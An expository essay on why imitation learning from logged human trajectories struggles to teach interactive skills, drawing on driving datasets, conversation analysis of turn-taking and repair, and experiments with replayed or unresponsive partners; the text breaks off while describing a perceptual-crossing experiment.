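# Why interactive behaviour is hard to learn from logged human trajectories

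## What a log of human interaction holds and how a machine learns from it

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour, usually people's. Engineers use it when they can collect examples of a task done well but cannot easily define what doing it well means. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists grasping, walking, navigation and animating virtual characters as uses, and driving from camera images as one of the earliest.

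Many tasks require a machine to adjust to people who are also adjusting to it, such as driving through a junction, making deliveries along a pavement or answering the telephone. There are many recordings of people doing this with each other. Whether a machine can learn the skill from these recordings depends on what they contain and on what copying them can teach.

### Two drivers at a junction

Two drivers, A and B, reach a junction at the same moment, on roads that cross at right angles. The junction has no signs, road markings or lights to show who has priority. B slows slightly, and A goes first. The encounter lasts a few seconds, and neither driver is likely to remember it.

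In 2021, the self-driving company Waymo released the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, one of the most widely used collections of recorded encounters like this one. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng et al., 2021) describes its 574 hours of traffic from six American cities, cut into about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds. Ten times a second, the log records a box for each road user the sensors detect, with the position of its centre, its length, width and height, the direction it faces, and its velocity. The dataset also includes a map of lane lines, road edges, stop signs and crosswalks, along with the state of any traffic lights.

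Two other datasets, filmed from drones, more closely resemble the junction of A and B. *The inD Dataset* (2019) covers four junctions without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany, each with its own right-of-way rules. It now holds tracks of 13,599 road users, sampled 25 times a second and accurate to about 10 centimetres, according to *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026). In *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019), Zhan, Sun and colleagues tracked 14,867 vehicles at three American junctions without traffic lights, where drivers who arrived almost together would "negotiate with each other by inching or even accelerating".

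Zhan and colleagues pick such encounters out of hours of ordinary traffic by estimating when each car will reach the point where the two paths cross. They divide each car's distance from that point by its speed, and count the cars as interacting if the two times ever come within three seconds of each other. Say A and B are both 24 metres away and travelling at 8 metres per second. Each needs three seconds, so the difference is zero and the pair counts. One second later, A has 16 metres left, and B, which has slowed to 7 metres per second, has 16.5. A now needs two more seconds and B nearly 2.4. The log records B's giving way only as this small, growing difference.

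Much more may have passed between A and B than the log records. B may have glanced across, lifted a hand from the wheel or flashed the headlights. A may have been looking the other way until the last moment. Zhan and colleagues mention queues of impatient drivers, some honking at the car in front. A log of boxes and velocities records the queue but not the honking.

Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, recorded signals and head movements that a log of boxes and velocities leaves out. They studied 124 encounters between drivers in a station car park in Leeds, where, as at the junction, it is often unclear who has priority. They used observers in the car park because a camera can miss a gesture or a turn of the head. In a third of the encounters at least one vehicle gave some signal, usually with its turn indicators. Other signals were rarer.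 A driver sounded the horn in one encounter and flashed the headlights in three, and the observers saw hand movements in 10 of the 105 encounters in which the drivers' hands were visible. Looking was more common, with at least one driver turning towards the other in 55 of 104 encounters. Who looked was modestly associated with who took priority (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), but had no detectable association with whether the other driver slowed down. Most of these encounters involved parking, so the figures may not carry over to a junction.

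A larger study suggests that trajectory logs preserve the main cues pedestrians use when crossing. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles honked or flashed their lights, and about 4% of the drivers gestured. Pedestrians questioned after crossing said they had relied mainly on cues such as the vehicle's speed and distance. Still, 89% of the pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, and a typical trajectory log does not record where they looked.

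Speed is also hard to interpret. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Barry Brown, who leads a research project there on self-driving cars among people, describes driving slowly or quickly as a way to show intentions, and says that computers struggle with this kind of social exchange. Logged speeds also differ slightly from actual speeds, because Waymo's software estimates each position from sensor readings taken before and after that moment, which smooths the tracks. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) argue that this smoothing removes hesitations and sudden braking. They filmed driverless taxis in Phoenix from a helicopter and found that, by comparison, the Waymo log contains too few short following distances and too few abrupt decelerations. The comparison is imperfect because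 the taxis' software had changed in the meantime and the Waymo log comes from several cities. But smoothing could flatten a slowing as slight as B's.

Sociologists who practise ethnomethodology and conversation analysis (EMCA) also work from recordings of ordinary encounters, but they use them to study how people produce orderly interaction and make it understandable to one another. *Conversation Analysis and the User Experience* describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst transcribes each encounter moment by moment, then compares encounters to find the practice they share. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) explains that no detail can be dismissed in advance as too small to matter. The analyst also tries to set prior theory aside. As *Everything Counts* (2025) explains, the evidence is limited to what participants visibly show each other.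 Recordings of everyday life therefore matter a great deal to EMCA researchers, because a video can show what one person did and how another took it, while an interview would give only a participant's opinion of the encounter. Haddington and Rauniomaa (2014), in *Interaction between road users*, used sound and video from British traffic to study how drivers offer each other space, and found that they do so through the car's position, mutual gaze, gestures and the car's own equipment. Deppermann, Laurier and Mondada, in *Overtaking as an interactional achievement*, likewise treat overtaking as something road users accomplish together.

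### How a machine copies a log

Here, a log is a fixed, time-ordered record of what people did, collected before training begins. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The learner is the policy being trained. The expert is the person or program whose behaviour the learner copies. An expert need not be especially skilled; Santana points out that human demonstrators hesitate and overshoot their turns. A partner is anyone who shares the situation with the learner and may react to it, including a stranger passing by. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps in one episode. Waymo's standard scenes last 9.1 seconds at ten steps a second, so their T is 91.

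Suppose the learner is to drive in A's place. Then A is the expert and B is the partner. (The same log could train a learner to drive like B, with the roles reversed.)

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. It first splits the log into pairs, each containing a situation s and the action a that the expert took in it. At the junction, s would be the map and the positions and velocities of both cars, and a would be what A did next. In the textbook case, the expert operates the machine by remote control, so the log records the commands directly. Drone footage doesn't record pedal or steering inputs, so engineers have to infer the action from the car's motion. When Zhan and colleagues tried imitation learning on their roundabout recordings, they used the car's future positions as the "action". *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential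 Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) uses the same collection to train a different type of planner. The planner takes in one second of past motion and produces a plan for the next three seconds. These durations are typical of such work.

The next step is to measure how badly the learner predicts. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, f(s, θ) for its output in situation s, and M for the number of pairs. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

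L(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, f(sⱼ, θ))

For a continuous action such as acceleration, the loss ℓ is usually the squared error. If A accelerated at 1.2 metres per second squared and the policy's output was 0.7, the loss on that pair is 0.5², or 0.25. For a choice between separate actions, such as going and waiting, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. If A went, the loss is about 0.22 for a policy that gave "go" a probability of 0.8, and about 2.3 for one that gave it 0.1.

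The computer then finds the small change in θ that would reduce the loss most steeply, makes that change, and repeats this over many small batches of pairs. The result is a policy, which can produce an action for any situation, including situations that are not in the log, although the procedure does not guarantee that the action will be sensible in those.

Two features of behaviour cloning matter a great deal for interaction. The first is that cutting the log into pairs discards their order. Santana notes that the usual derivation treats every pair as independent of the others, although A's going was a response to B's slowing. Engineers recover some of the order by including the last second or so of motion in the description of the situation. The second is that behaviour cloning is offline, meaning that the data are complete before training starts and the learner only predicts during it.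 In interactive learning, the learner acts while it is still being taught, and its actions bring in new data. In DAgger, the best-known example, an expert shows what to do in the situations that the learner has reached. "Interactive" here describes the training, so a robot arm can learn interactively from its teacher even if its task involves no partner.

### Three gaps

Suppose a learner trained on thousands of junction encounters predicts A's next move well on recordings it has not seen. If engineers then have it act in A's place, facing a new B, it can still go wrong for at least three reasons.

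1. *Unrecorded cues* are things that the participants used and the log leaves out. In one recorded encounter B slowed while looking at A, and A accelerated at 2 metres per second squared. In another, B slowed by the same amount while peering at a street sign, and A braked just as hard. In the log the two situations are identical. If they are equally common, the squared error is smallest at the average of the two actions, which is zero, and the learner rolls into the junction at constant speed. Neither human driver did that.

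2. *Unvisited states* are situations that the expert never got into but the learner will. The human drivers in A's position either crossed briskly or held back. The learner sets off a little late, brakes, and comes to rest with its bonnet across B's path. No pair in the log gives A's action from there. The technical name for this mismatch between the situations in the training data and those that the learner's own actions bring about is covariate shift.

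3. *Unelicited reactions* are what partners would have done had the learner, and not the recorded person, been acting. B slowed for a driver who came up to the junction at a steady 8 metres per second. A more hesitant approach might have led B to slow further, or to take the hesitation as an invitation and go. The log contains one course of events. If engineers replay it around the learner, B's car moves exactly as it did on the day, whatever the learner does.

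Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that replayed motions are better suited to tests in which the other vehicles move independently of the car under test, for instance because that car lacks the right of way. Vehicles at an unmarked junction do not move independently, because each driver is waiting to see what the other will do.

Unvisited states and unelicited reactions often occur together, but handling them takes different knowledge. If the learner's car has its bonnet across B's path, an experienced driver in the passenger seat could tell the learner what to do, but might be no better than anyone else at predicting what B is about to do.

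A bigger log may close some of these gaps. A log of a million crossings will include a few human drivers who stalled halfway, and what they did next. Because vehicles mostly drive straight ahead at a constant speed, Ettinger and colleagues searched far more driving data than they published to find merges, unprotected turns and close passes. More hours will not add B's glance to a log that records only boxes; capturing it takes video or an observer at the roadside. A large log will also contain other drivers in B's position reacting to other hesitant drivers in A's, but it is not obvious when their reactions can stand in for those of a B who meets the machine. For each gap, we therefore need to ask whether more data of the same kind can close it or whether the learner has to take part.

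## How people coordinate move by move

When B slowed at the junction, A took this to mean that B was giving way, although a driver may also slow down to read a street sign. Since the 1960s, EMCA researchers have studied how people make their movements, and especially their words, recognisable to each other as particular actions. Their work on talk came first and is still the most detailed. It is also the basis for an argument that a machine cannot learn this skill merely by fitting logged trajectories.

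### Understanding as something people do

Harold Garfinkel, the American sociologist who founded ethnomethodology, held that people make their actions *accountable*. Bassetti, Blanzieri and colleagues explain in *Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents* that people act so that any other member of their society who is present can see at once what they are doing and could report it. They explain themselves in words only when trouble arises. For example, someone who joins a queue stands behind the last person and faces the same way, so others can see that they are queuing without having to ask.

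Accountability depends on shared expectations. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* gives the example of buying a round of drinks in a pub. Nobody notices when the others later buy a round in return, but if one of them never does, the rest notice, look for an explanation and may punish the offender if they find none. The expectation is therefore more than a description of what usually happens, because people use it to interpret each other's actions, even those that depart from it.

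Garfinkel also rejected the idea that people understand each other by drawing on a common stock of meanings. He described mutual understanding as "an operation rather than a common intersection of overlapping sets" (quoted in Tisserand, Armetta and colleagues, 2023, *Sequential annotations for naturally-occurring HRI*).

In *Some essential features of common understandings*, Garfinkel (1967) had students write down an ordinary conversation on the left side of a sheet and what they and their partners had understood on the right. One student had told his wife that their son Dana had put a penny in a parking meter that day without being picked up. She asked whether he had taken Dana to the record store. The right side is much longer and includes things neither of them said. Dana is four and had always needed lifting to reach the meter. The penny meant that father and son had stopped somewhere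 together, and the wife already knew of a stop at the record store.

Garfinkel concluded that the sense of a remark develops as the conversation goes on. Each speaker waited to hear more in order to understand what they had been talking about. He contrasted this with looking up "precoded entries on a memory drum", where the hearer would pick one meaning from a fixed list. The evidence is weaker because the husband wrote both columns afterwards, including his wife's side. But her question about the record store is separate evidence, because it makes sense only if she had worked out that they had stopped somewhere.

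In a second exercise, 23 students asked friends and acquaintances to clarify ordinary remarks, and reported 25 encounters. When a woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She seemed stunned, then replied angrily that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. Another student's fiancée put up with the questions for a minute and a half, then demanded that they stop and hid behind a magazine. Garfinkel printed only a selection of the reports, so we can't tell from them how often people react like this. Still, the anger makes more sense if people feel entitled to have others fill in what they leave out than if vagueness is simply a defect of everyday talk.

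### Taking turns

If people work out meaning as they talk, they need an orderly way to take turns. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), describes one based on audio recordings of natural conversations. It starts from the observations that one person usually talks at a time, overlaps are common but brief, and most changes of speaker involve little or no gap. Yet nobody fixes in advance who will speak, in what order or for how long.

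In their model, speakers build turns from units, which in English may be a word, a phrase, a clause or a whole sentence. While a unit is under way, listeners can tell roughly what it will take to finish it. This is *projection*. The point at which the unit could first be complete is a *transition-relevance place*, and there the following rules apply, in this order:

1. If the current speaker has selected someone, for instance by asking that person a question, the person selected has the right and the duty to speak next.
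2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue, but need not.
4. If the current speaker does continue, the first three rules apply again at the next transition-relevance place, and so on until someone else takes over.

The order prevents two people from having a right to the same turn, which could happen if selecting the next speaker and starting to talk had equal standing. It also puts time pressure on everyone. A speaker who wants to choose a successor has to do it before the unit could end, because after that anyone may start talking. Someone else who wants the turn has to start as soon as the unit could end, before the current speaker goes on.

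Overlaps are good evidence of projection. In one of the recordings, a man is asked "What's yer name again please sir" and starts on his name before the questioner has finished saying "please sir". The question could have ended at "again", and he had anticipated that. Sacks and colleagues leave open how listeners do this, and suggest that linguists could help find out.

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation*, timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of everyday conversation in ten languages. The average gap was about a fifth of a second, ranging from close to zero in Japanese to just under half a second in Danish. A fifth of a second is too short to notice a silence and then think of a reply, so people must begin preparing their answers before the question ends. The study covered only one kind of question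 and did not test the turn-taking rules themselves, but we would expect such short gaps if people followed them.

Under these rules, the length of a turn depends on the listeners as well as the speaker. In one transcript, a woman telling a story about a card game reaches a point where she could stop. Nobody speaks for half a second, and she carries on. If someone had come in, her turn would have been shorter. Sacks and colleagues therefore treat the turn as something that speaker and listeners produce together. A learner trained to copy the storyteller would have to take account of the others' silence, or it would learn only that people telling such stories talk for a long time.

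Speakers also fit what they say to the people they are talking to, which Sacks and colleagues call *recipient design*. It affects the choice of words and topics, and even how people begin and end conversations. In one conversation, Sy asks Jim whether he saw *Death of a Salesman* the night before. Jim says no, and says no again when Sy asks "Never seen it?" Then Sy asks "Ever seen it?", and Jay answers. "Never" follows up Jim's answer, while "ever" puts the question to someone new. Sy may also have looked at Jay, but an audio recording cannot show that.

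### Pairs, next turns and repair

A question calls for an answer, and a greeting for a greeting. Conversation analysts call these *adjacency pairs*. Tisserand and colleagues explain that speakers use the pair as a norm to work out what others are doing, rather than following it as an instruction. The first half of a pair does not cause the second. In their made-up example, a visitor answers an offer of help with "Well, hum, I'm just waiting for my friend". The "well, hum" signals that this is not the kind of reply the offer invited.

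Pairs also affect how people leave. Schegloff and Sacks point out in *Opening up Closings* that the people in a conversation have to bring it to a close. Under the turn-taking rules, they should rarely part straight after one of them has been asked a question. In *Talk to You Later*, Rollet and Clavel describe two encounters in a busy hall in which Pepper, a small humanoid robot, asked someone's name. One person gave her name, and the other looked at the robot's face for a moment and walked off. Rollet and Clavel observe that people normally soften their departure before leaving another person. The robot used the same words both times, but only one encounter produced a question and answer.

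A reply also shows how the person replying understood the previous turn. Someone who apologises, for example, has taken it as a complaint. Sacks and colleagues call this a "proof procedure" for analysing turns. It primarily helps the speakers, who can use it to spot misunderstandings, but it also helps researchers, who need not guess at what people privately thought.

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks print a short exchange from a civil defence headquarters. Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open. Zebrach says "Most of 'em" and starts pointing. Annie sees that he has misunderstood and tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. "Oh", says Zebrach. Behaviour cloning would split this exchange into pairs of situation and action, and one pair would be Annie's question and Zebrach's answer. The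 learner would be trained to reproduce his misunderstanding, even though Annie corrects it in the next line.

*Repair* is how people notice and fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff and colleagues prefer this word to "correction" because people often repair talk that contains no mistake. For example, a man begins to say that the bell rang, breaks off, and says that the doorbell rang. Mistakes can also go unrepaired, as when a saleswoman calls a single perfume "the newest fragrances" and her customer lets it pass.

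Speakers start most repairs themselves, usually within the same turn. When listeners start one, they mostly do so in the next turn, with "Huh?" or "Who?" or by repeating a few words, and they often leave the speaker to fix the problem. When Ken asks whether Al is there today, Dan says yes. Two seconds pass, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes his answer to "Well he was". Annie's correction came one turn later than this, after Zebrach had shown his misunderstanding. In *Repair after Next Turn*, Schegloff regards this position as the last regular opportunity in conversation to restore a shared understanding.

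People often need these practices. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined about 48 hours of video of informal conversation in twelve languages. They counted only repairs started by someone other than the speaker and found just over 2,000. That is about one every 1.4 minutes, so a participant who could not respond to "Huh?" would soon have difficulty.

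### On foot and on the road

Sacks and colleagues list the regulation of traffic at intersections among the activities that people organise by taking turns. They add that each turn-taking system adapts to its activity, so the rules of conversation do not necessarily hold at an intersection.

*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) reviews a series of studies of walking that began with the sociologist Erving Goffman, who noticed that people move through public places either alone or in a group he called a "with". Ryave and Schenkein used video to study how people walk so that others can see they are together, and how others recognise this. Pedestrians avoid cutting through a group, and they can recognise that a parent and child are together even when the two are some distance apart. A passer-by could walk between two strangers who were the same distance apart without offending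 anyone.

Lee and Watson watched crowds in the London Underground and at the Belleville market in Paris. People heading the same way fell in behind one another, forming what Lee and Watson call "flow files". They also found that different situations have their own standard pace. People join a queue in a way that others can recognise, and they are closer together there than when walking elsewhere. Mondada and colleagues studied outreach workers approaching passers-by in the street. As the workers came closer, the passers-by accepted or refused the approach by adjusting their steps.

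Coordination between drivers has clear parallels in talk. When driver B slows, driver A can anticipate a stop and set off before B has stopped, just as a listener can answer before a question is over. By setting off, A shows that he has taken the slowing as giving way. If B slowed only to read a sign and keeps rolling, one of them has to brake to repair the misunderstanding. Haddington and Rauniomaa's drivers, who offer each other space, fit this description well.

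The comparison has limits. Drivers do not wait for each other to finish moving, so their actions have no boundaries as clear as the end of a question. A driver who misreads another cannot always correct the mistake afterwards, as Annie could. The figures for response gaps and repairs come from conversation, so they do not show how often road users misunderstand each other.

### The argument about logs

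The EMCA account suggests an argument about what machines can learn from logged trajectories:

1. What a move is depends on what it follows and on how others take it up.
2. The people involved settle this between them as they go.
3. A trajectory file preserves their movements but not the settling.
4. Therefore, fitting the trajectories does not by itself make a learner competent to take part.

The opening claim comes from EMCA research, and a study in a Paris science museum illustrates it. For *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) recorded 100 encounters between visitors and a Pepper robot in the museum's hall, and another 100 in a laboratory there that was open to the public. In one encounter, the robot explains where its name comes from. A girl called Emilie laughs, and the robot says "pardon?", as it is programmed to do when it hears sounds but can't make out words.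 Emilie protests that she said nothing. Two companions tell her that the robot has introduced itself but she hasn't, so she tells it her name. Rudaz and Licoppe argue that her companions retroactively turned the robot's explanation into an introduction.

Uptake alone does not settle what a move means, though. Zebrach took Annie's question to be about shelters, and she overruled him. Emilie's case shows that people can make a recognisable action out of a move whose maker did not intend that action, but not that a move can become whatever others take it to be.

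EMCA researchers also claim that people settle these matters as they go. Garfinkel meant this when he described people waiting for more in order to understand what has gone before, and the turn-taking rules allot only one turn at a time.

The last two steps apply these ideas to machine learning, though Garfinkel and Sacks were not writing about training data. Rollet and Clavel come closer to the topic when they contrast conversation analysis, which ties the meaning of an action to its circumstances, with supervised learning, which needs stable features and a small number of categories. They treat this tension as workable, and their own project uses detailed transcripts to choose categories for a system that predicts when people are about to walk away from a robot.

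Tisserand and colleagues agree that engineers cannot write out the rules of conversation as a script, and that a machine cannot tell what a person is doing from words alone. But they think it is worth training a statistical model on recordings in which conversation analysts have marked how each turn relates to the others. Transcribing one minute of their recordings of a library robot takes about an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to get through the 574 hours of traffic in the Waymo dataset. Traffic might go faster than talk, but the estimate gives a rough idea of how much interpretation a raw log still needs.

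### Analysing an encounter and taking part in one

Conversation analysts work from recordings, which is a serious problem for the argument. They hold that people display their understanding to each other openly. If they are right, a good enough recording also contains the settling, and the third step is false as a general claim about recordings.

Even trajectory files record some of the cues people use to coordinate. They show that B slowed, A went, and B held back until A was clear. In many encounters at a junction, those movements may be all the coordination there was. The pedestrians Lee and colleagues studied also relied mainly on cues that a trajectory file preserves. The third step should therefore be read as a claim about unrecorded cues, and its strength depends on how much a particular log omits.

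A sufficiently good model might also recover some of the missing cues from context. Whether two pedestrians belong together is a promising case, because a log of positions would show if they had walked side by side for several minutes before a gap opened between them. Brown and colleagues cite recent work that predicts who belongs to a moving group from people's orientation and their distance from each other. Similarly, a driver looking for a street may have been going slowly since the previous corner.

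Context of this kind helps only if it is there before the learner has to act. An analyst can watch the whole encounter and then go back. Suppose that half the drivers who slow as B did are giving way, that the other half are reading a sign, and that the log shows no difference between them up to that moment. Suppose also that two seconds later 90% of those giving way are still going slowly, compared with 20% of those reading signs. The analyst sees a car that is still slow after two seconds, and can work out the probability that its driver was giving way:

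0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

A has to decide two seconds earlier, when the probability is still 0.5. Training on a million more encounters of the same kind would estimate that probability more precisely, but would not move it closer to 0.82. A needs another cue, such as the direction of B's gaze, or has to do something that prompts B to reveal more.

Besides hindsight, analysts have the advantage that they can already do what they are studying. For *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis*, Peter Wallis looked through transcripts of people booking travel with a computer, found the places where they swore at it, and worked backwards to see what had gone wrong. He treats swearing as a sanction, like showing annoyance at a friend who never buys a round. He acknowledges that the researcher uses common sense, as a member of the same community as the speakers,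 to explain why someone said a particular thing at a particular point. The success of conversation analysis therefore shows that recordings are enough for an already competent person to analyse an encounter, but not that someone could become competent from recordings alone.

The argument establishes only that a good fit to logged trajectories doesn't guarantee the ability to take part, not that no learner could acquire that ability from logs. With enough recordings of enough different encounters, a model might pick up much of what an analyst takes for granted, and language models are a test of this for talk. Bassetti and colleagues, who know the EMCA literature well, expect that training data from particular cultural settings could help artificial agents recover from awkward moments in conversation.

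An analyst's opinion of B's slowing has no effect on B, but a learner in A's seat has to move or visibly fail to move, and B will take that as meaning something whether or not the engineers intended it. When a self-driving car stops for no apparent reason, other drivers have to decide whether it is yielding. The learner then needs to see how they have interpreted the stop and correct any misunderstanding, as Annie did with Zebrach.

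Human drivers who are unsure of each other often inch forward to see what the other will do. A learner can copy the inching from a log, but the log does not contain the other driver's reaction to the learner's inching.

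## Experiments that replace or disable a live partner

Psychologists can test how much a partner's reactions matter by removing them. They might replace a live partner with a recording, or have someone listen to a conversation without being able to join in, and then measure how well people still perform.

### Babies and replayed mothers

Murray and Trevarthen pioneered the replay method in the 1980s with mothers and young babies. The mother and baby see and hear each other over closed-circuit television. After some live play, the experimenters show the baby a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. She smiles and talks just as she did live, but no longer in response to what the baby is doing.

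In a related test, the mother looks at the baby with a blank face and says nothing. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* reports that babies from two months old reliably pay her less attention and show less pleasure, but describes replay as the more stringent test. A blank face removes the mother's smiles and voice as well as her responses. A replay keeps the same smiles and voice, so only the timing is wrong.

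*Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face* summarises findings that replay confused and upset babies of six to twelve weeks, who happily went back to playing once their mothers were live again. Babies tire quickly, but tiredness alone is unlikely to explain their distress, because the return of the live picture should not have cheered up tired babies.

However, *Are Young Infants Sensitive to Interpersonal Contingency?* (Rochat, Neisser and Marian, 1998) found no reliable difference in how two-month-olds responded to live and replayed mothers. In *Facing the perfect contingency*, Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues showed fourteen nine-week-olds their own image rather than their mothers, first live, then replayed, then live again. The babies responded differently to the live image and the replay. On some measures, a baby's behaviour in one live period correlated with its behaviour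 in the other, but not with its behaviour during the replay. When ten of the babies returned at 13 weeks, this correlation was gone. The sample is small and a baby's own image is an unusual partner, but the result suggests that very young babies can detect whether what they see depends on what they do.

The evidence from toddlers is clearer. *In the Living Room and Across the Screen* reviews studies in which children in their second year were more likely to play with and imitate someone who responded to them over video chat than the same person in a recording. The screen itself does not seem to explain the weaker response to recordings, since babies of six to twelve months smiled and looked at their mothers as often when playing peek-a-boo over video chat as in person.

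*A Non-Humanoid Robot in the "Uncanny Valley"* points out that these designs make it hard to separate the effect of responsiveness from the effect of being human, because only a human can react flexibly enough to play the live partner. The experiments also mostly measure attention and mood. They show that babies notice when a partner stops responding, but not how much worse two people coordinate without responses.

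### Listening without taking part

The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues hold that a speaker and a listener work out together what the speaker is referring to. The listener may suggest another wording ("you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?") or ask the speaker to repeat something, and the speaker may add details and check that the listener has understood (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992). If this is right, someone who hears every word but cannot join in should understand less than someone who can.

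In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, Schober and Clark (1989) had one person tell another how to arrange a set of unfamiliar figures while a third person listened and tried to arrange the same figures. The overhearers made more mistakes than the people the speaker was addressing. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark count this result as confirming their theory.

The overhearers knew the language and heard the same words as the addressees, so neither factor can explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the speaker fits the words to the addressee and moves on once the addressee has understood. If the addressee recognises the L-shaped thing at once, an overhearer who is still lost cannot ask for clarification.

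Like Schober and Clark's overhearers, a model trained on transcripts receives words meant for somebody else, but its task is different. The overhearers had to follow one particular conversation. A model trained on thousands of conversations needs to learn how people ask questions when they are lost, rather than which figure a speaker meant in a particular exchange. The transcripts contain many examples of such questions.

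### Tapping in time

Finger-tapping is simple enough for researchers to measure every adjustment people make. In *Follow you, follow me*, Konvalinka and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people to tap a given beat while staying in time with a sound, which came from either the other person's taps or a computer.

When both people could hear each other, neither led. They adjusted their timing from one tap to the next, one shortening the interval while the other lengthened it. For example, if Ann taps 20 milliseconds after Ben, she might shorten her next interval by 20 milliseconds to catch up, while he lengthens his by the same amount to wait for her. Ann would then be 20 milliseconds early, and both would have to correct again. Konvalinka and colleagues call such people "hyper-followers".

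Despite all this correcting, people synchronised as well with an irregular human partner who responded to them as with a computer that kept regular time but did not respond. They did worse with a partner that was both irregular and unresponsive, so either responsiveness or regularity could make up for the lack of the other.

A recording of a person, such as driver B's approach replayed around a learner, generally has neither advantage. The tapping results suggest that even a competent human would find the recording harder to deal with than the original B.

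Still, people can coordinate well with a partner who does not respond if they can predict what the partner will do. *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction* cites a study in which pianists playing duets with recordings kept time better with recordings of themselves than with recordings of other pianists, although the timing of the recordings was comparable. No recording could adjust to them, so the advantage probably came from knowing how they would play.

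Responding to each other can even make coordination worse. *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination* describes three experiments in which two people had to match each other's movements in space and time, although the two demands conflicted. Pairs did as well when a leader could not see the follower as when both could see each other and neither had a role, although a further statistical check did not find strong evidence that the two arrangements were equally good. Pairs with assigned roles who could see each other did worse. When leaders couldn't respond, followers adapted by speeding up at corners and slowing down on the straight lines. Traffic lights similarly give drivers roles, and a driver with a green light needs to negotiate much less than A and B did at their unmarked junction.

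### Walkers looking at their phones

When two crowds walk towards each other, they quickly form lanes as someone at the front finds a way through and others follow. *Mutual anticipation can contribute to self-organization in human crowds* (Murakami, Feliciani and colleagues, 2021) tested whether lane formation depends on people anticipating each other. According to *If you look at your phone while walking, you're an agent of chaos* (Greenwood, 2021), two groups of students, more than 50 in all, walked towards each other along a walkway about nine metres long at the University of Tokyo. In some runs, three of them had to add single-digit numbers on their phones as they walked.

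Three students distracted by their phones made no difference at the back of a group, presumably because they could follow the people in front. When they walked at the front, the whole group moved much more slowly and clear lanes took longer to form. The distracted students took large sideways steps to avoid people, and the students without phones also moved less smoothly than usual. Murakami and colleagues conclude that people normally cooperate to avoid collisions.

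They suggested that a walker who looks down at a phone deprives others of a useful cue, because people look where they are about to go. A later experiment with pairs counts against this explanation. In *Spontaneous behavioral coordination between avoiding pedestrians requires mutual anticipation rather than mutual gaze* (2022), two people walked towards each other and normally coordinated their speed and angle until they had passed. Distracting one of them reduced this coordination, but hiding their gaze from each other did not change how they walked. People may therefore get enough information from watching an oncoming walker's body move. If so, a good log of trajectories preserves much of what people need to pass each other, as Lee and colleagues' study suggested for pedestrians crossing the road.

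The distracted students in the crowd experiment were less responsive, but they also moved more erratically, and anybody would have trouble avoiding an erratic walker. The tapping experiment showed that an unresponsive partner is much easier to deal with if the partner is regular. To separate the two effects in a crowd, researchers would need walkers who ignored everyone else but kept a steady pace and direction.

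Gaze matters more when pedestrians have to work out who is with whom. In *Invisible walls*, Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues (2026) placed two actors on busy campus paths and recorded whether passers-by walked between them. In the first experiment, with 1,861 pedestrians in the analysis, the actors kept their bodies turned towards each other but looked either at each other or down at their phones. The odds that a pedestrian would walk between them were about a third as high when they looked at each other as when they looked at their phones. Talking halved the odds if the actors were looking at their phones, but made no further difference if they were looking at each other.

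A log of positions and body directions would omit the cue from the actors' gaze. A model trained on that log could at best learn how often people walk between any two people standing like this.

Terwilliger and colleagues also observed distracted passers-by. Among the 686 pedestrians analysed in their second experiment, those using a phone had about twice the odds of walking between the actors. The result is only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not assign phone use, so phone users may differ from other pedestrians in other ways.

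### A partner and a decoy

In all these experiments, the live partner and the substitute differ, or may differ, in more than responsiveness. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart devised a task that removes nearly all the other differences (*Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, 2009). The task centres on what they call *perceptual crossing*, in which two people perceive each other at the same moment, as when their eyes meet. Lenay and Stewart give the details and the numbers in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (2012).

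Call the two participants Alice and Bob. They sit blindfolded in separate rooms. Each moves a computer mouse with one hand and rests a finger of the other hand on a set of small pins. The mouse moves a marker, four pixels wide, along an invisible line of 600 pixels whose ends join to form a loop. Whenever Alice's marker touches something on the line, the pins press against her finger. They feel the same whatever she has touched. She can encounter three things:

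- *Bob's marker.* When the two markers touch, Alice and Bob both feel it.
- *A decoy.* This stays exactly 50 pixels from Bob's marker, so it moves precisely as he does. When Alice touches it, she feels it and Bob feels nothing.
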